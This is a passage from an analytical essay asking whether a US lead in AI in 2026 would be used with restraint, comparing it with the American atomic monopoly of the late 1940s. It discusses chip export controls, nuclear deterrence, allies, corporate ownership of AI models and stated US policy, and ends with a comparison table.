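The United States already uses economic pressure to protect its lead. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

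The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that issued the rule, says it closes a loophole that lets Chinese companies get around existing limits by renting chips in other countries (BIS 2026). That is a fair description, but the rule also resembles the Combined Development Trust's attempt to buy up the world's uranium in the 1940s. Although the Trust paid for its ore, in both cases Washington tried to slow a rival by controlling a scarce material, and other countries had to adjust.

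Withholding chips from China is not compellence, because the United States has not attached a demand to it. The 90-day deadline comes closer, but it targets data-centre operators rather than the Chinese government. Officials can also deny that they are applying economic pressure by calling the rule ordinary trade policy, much as Lovett avoided openly making Marshall aid conditional on British uranium. The United States has not tightened every control. The November rule also formally removed most of a 2025 regulation that would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and restricted exports of some AI models.

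Less deadly methods, such as restricting access to chips, probably make coercion more likely and mass killing less likely. A president who can get much of what he wants this way has less reason to consider anything worse. He also has less reason to hold back from coercion, because it would not cause deaths like those that troubled Truman.

### Doubt about victory and nuclear retaliation

A rival's AI programme is easier to locate than the Soviet atomic programme was. Cottier and Bye used commercial satellite images to identify the buildings at Horinger that probably contain AI chips, and saw signs that cooling fans on some of them were turning. This removes one of the practical obstacles that protected the Soviet Union.

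A government could still have serious doubts about the result of an attack. A cyberattack may depend on a software flaw that the rival fixes the day before, and the attacker cannot rehearse on the rival's real systems without risking discovery. A very capable AI system might give its government better forecasts than the Joint Chiefs had. Its forecasts might also be confident and wrong, and nobody would have a record of similar wars to check them against.

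The greatest change since the 1940s is that rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Russia and China can both destroy American cities, so an American president who wanted a decisive victory over either would first have to disable almost all of its nuclear forces.

Using advanced AI to disable a rival's entire nuclear arsenal would be extremely difficult. Suppose the rival has 500 warheads and the attack has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one. On average five would survive, and the chance of disabling all 500 would be less than 1 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per warhead, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survived. This calculation is too simple, because the outcomes for different warheads could be linked. A single flaw in a command network might let the attacker disable all of them, but if the rival had already repaired it, the attacker might disable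 none.

Rivals' nuclear weapons are probably the strongest reason to expect restraint from a future AI leader, and the United States faced no such deterrent during its nuclear monopoly. But nuclear weapons deter invasion much better than they deter smaller harms. Stalin blockaded Berlin without provoking a nuclear response, and a country with a lead in AI could similarly use sabotage and export controls too limited to justify one.

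A rival's nuclear weapons would also stop protecting it if AI made a disarming attack reliable. A rival that saw this coming might threaten to use its weapons while it still could. The years before a lead became decisive could therefore be more dangerous than the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons to lose.

### Allies and the size of the arsenal

The danger to western Europe may have restrained the United States more consistently than anything else in the 1940s, and US allies are still exposed today. Chinese missiles can reach Japan and South Korea, and a war could destroy or cut off the factories in Taiwan that make most of the world's advanced chips. An American president would have to weigh losing those chips as well as the danger to the people there.

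Allies, however, have less say over how the United States would attack. In the 1940s Washington needed British airfields for its bombers, whereas it can launch a cyberattack from its own territory without asking anyone. To restrict chips, Washington may need help from the countries that make chips and chipmaking machinery, but the November rule shows that it can also impose licence requirements on friendly countries.

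The supply of weapons differs even more. The United States had to build each bomb separately, but a company that has trained an AI model can copy it at almost no cost and run as many copies as its chips allow. Weaker countries now face the shortage because they have fewer chips. Epoch AI expects the United States to have 73 times Huawei's supply of the fast memory that AI chips need in 2026, and 11 times in 2028. It also expects Nvidia to extend its lead in computing per unit of memory over that period.

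A government with advanced AI would still need ships, ammunition and soldiers to occupy territory, and it would still have to manufacture any new weapon, however brilliant the design. It could therefore use an AI lead for cyberattacks well before it could use one for conquest.

### Companies in place of a commission

The AEC owned the American atomic bombs, but private companies own the leading AI models, and most of the federal government's checks on them are voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'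 Safety Accord*; CBS News, 2026, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Private ownership of advanced AI could restrain a president. A president who wanted to use a company's model against another country would need the company's cooperation or the legal power to compel it, and engineers could resign or go to the newspapers. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, had no right to refuse the president its bombs.

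Advanced AI could make restraint harder, because the president is no longer the only person who has to hold back. If five companies have dangerous models, it does not help much that four are cautious when the fifth is reckless. Models are also harder to guard than bombs were. Someone who stole the design of the plutonium bomb still had to make plutonium, which took the Soviet Union years, but someone who steals a finished AI model can run it on any suitable chips.

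Anthropic has recently limited its own AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down enough to build AI safely, with laws to govern the pace. The company has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

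These steps will probably gain little time by themselves. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up as progress accelerates, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

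Amodei also suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation by about two months. If Chinese companies did not also slow down, the delay would use up about two thirds of the American lead by Raschka's measure, or between a sixth and a third of it by Amodei's. Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary, which is far longer than any estimate of the lead, and that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

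Anthropic's delay is a different kind of restraint from the one at issue in the 1940s. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep export controls on China. He proposes building more carefully while staying ahead, and a rival cannot infer from that how the United States would use its lead.

### What Washington says about limits

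The United States has made no offer on AI comparable to the Baruch Plan. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei and other AI executives called for a slowdown, Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Eight days later, he told the United Nations that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

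Trump repeated the point on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, but reports differ on one word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation", and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also uses "robust". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) instead uses "globalist", which would mean he opposed international limits but not necessarily strict American ones. His September speech makes "globalist" plausible. In both versions, he rejected international control.

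He also said at the summit that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, and Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on AI safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A country that is behind has an interest in limiting the country ahead, as the Soviet Union did when Gromyko proposed banning the bomb. Xi's call is therefore weak evidence of what China would accept, and Washington has not tested it with an offer.

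Speeches are also poor evidence of what a president would do in a crisis. Truman's government offered international control while it kept building bombs, and Trump could turn out to be more cautious than he sounds. But the US government in 2026 is less willing to accept limits than it was in 1946, even though its offer then was self-serving.

### A lead with no obvious end

The Soviet test of August 1949 clearly marked the end of the monopoly, but AI progress comes in many smaller steps. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, but K3.1 Pro's gap had grown to 93 days a month later. These figures do not show when China will catch up, and a government could hide a much better model from those who compile them.

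Satellites can help outsiders estimate hardware, but only roughly. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger has a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Even with an exact count, an observer would not know what software the chips were running. A leader could therefore overestimate or underestimate its advantage as badly as American officials did in the 1940s.

Gradual progress probably reduces the temptation to attack at a particular moment, since there may be no final point at which an attack would still work. It also gives weaker countries time to adapt. But a country that expects its lead to last only a few months cannot wait comfortably for its position to improve, the way Truman could when his advisers expected the monopoly to last for years. If the lead became usable, the short time available would increase the pressure to act.

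A short lead could also matter more. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors without human help. If this made research ten times as fast, a rival three months behind would lack progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. A gap that looks harmless today might then give the leader a real military advantage.

It will also be harder to judge afterwards whether the leader in AI showed restraint, because its period of dominance will have no clear beginning or end. Historians can ask what the United States did between August 1945 and August 1949 because they know when it was the only country with the bomb. A period of AI dominance might begin in a private laboratory and end before other governments know about it.

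The last column of this table contains judgements, and most of them assume a much larger American lead than the present one.

| Condition | 1945 to 1949 | December 2026 | Judgement: is restraint more or less likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cost | Atomic raids could kill millions | Cyber and economic pressure may kill few people | Less likely for coercion, more likely for mass killing |
| Doubt about victory | Planners could not locate enough atomic plants or agree how many bombers would get through | Satellites can find data centres, but the result of an attack is still uncertain | Slightly less likely |
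| Nuclear retaliation | The Soviet Union had no bomb | Russia and China can destroy American cities | Much more likely for open attack, little change for quieter pressure |
| Exposed allies | The Red Army could overrun western Europe, and bombers needed British bases | Asian allies and Taiwan's chip factories are exposed, but cyberattacks need no foreign bases | Slightly less likely |
| Scarce arsenal | The stockpile grew from 2 bombs to 170 | Companies can copy models, and the United States has far more chips | Less likely |
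| Civilian custody | A civilian agency owned the bombs, and the president decided on their use | Companies own the models, under mostly voluntary federal checks | Uncertain, because companies could refuse to help or compete recklessly |
| International limits | Washington offered control on terms that favoured itself | Washington rejects international control but has a hotline with China | Less likely |
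| End of the lead | Officials expected it to last for years, and a detectable test ended it | The lead is months in models and probably years in chips, with no clear test | Less likely if the lead becomes usable |
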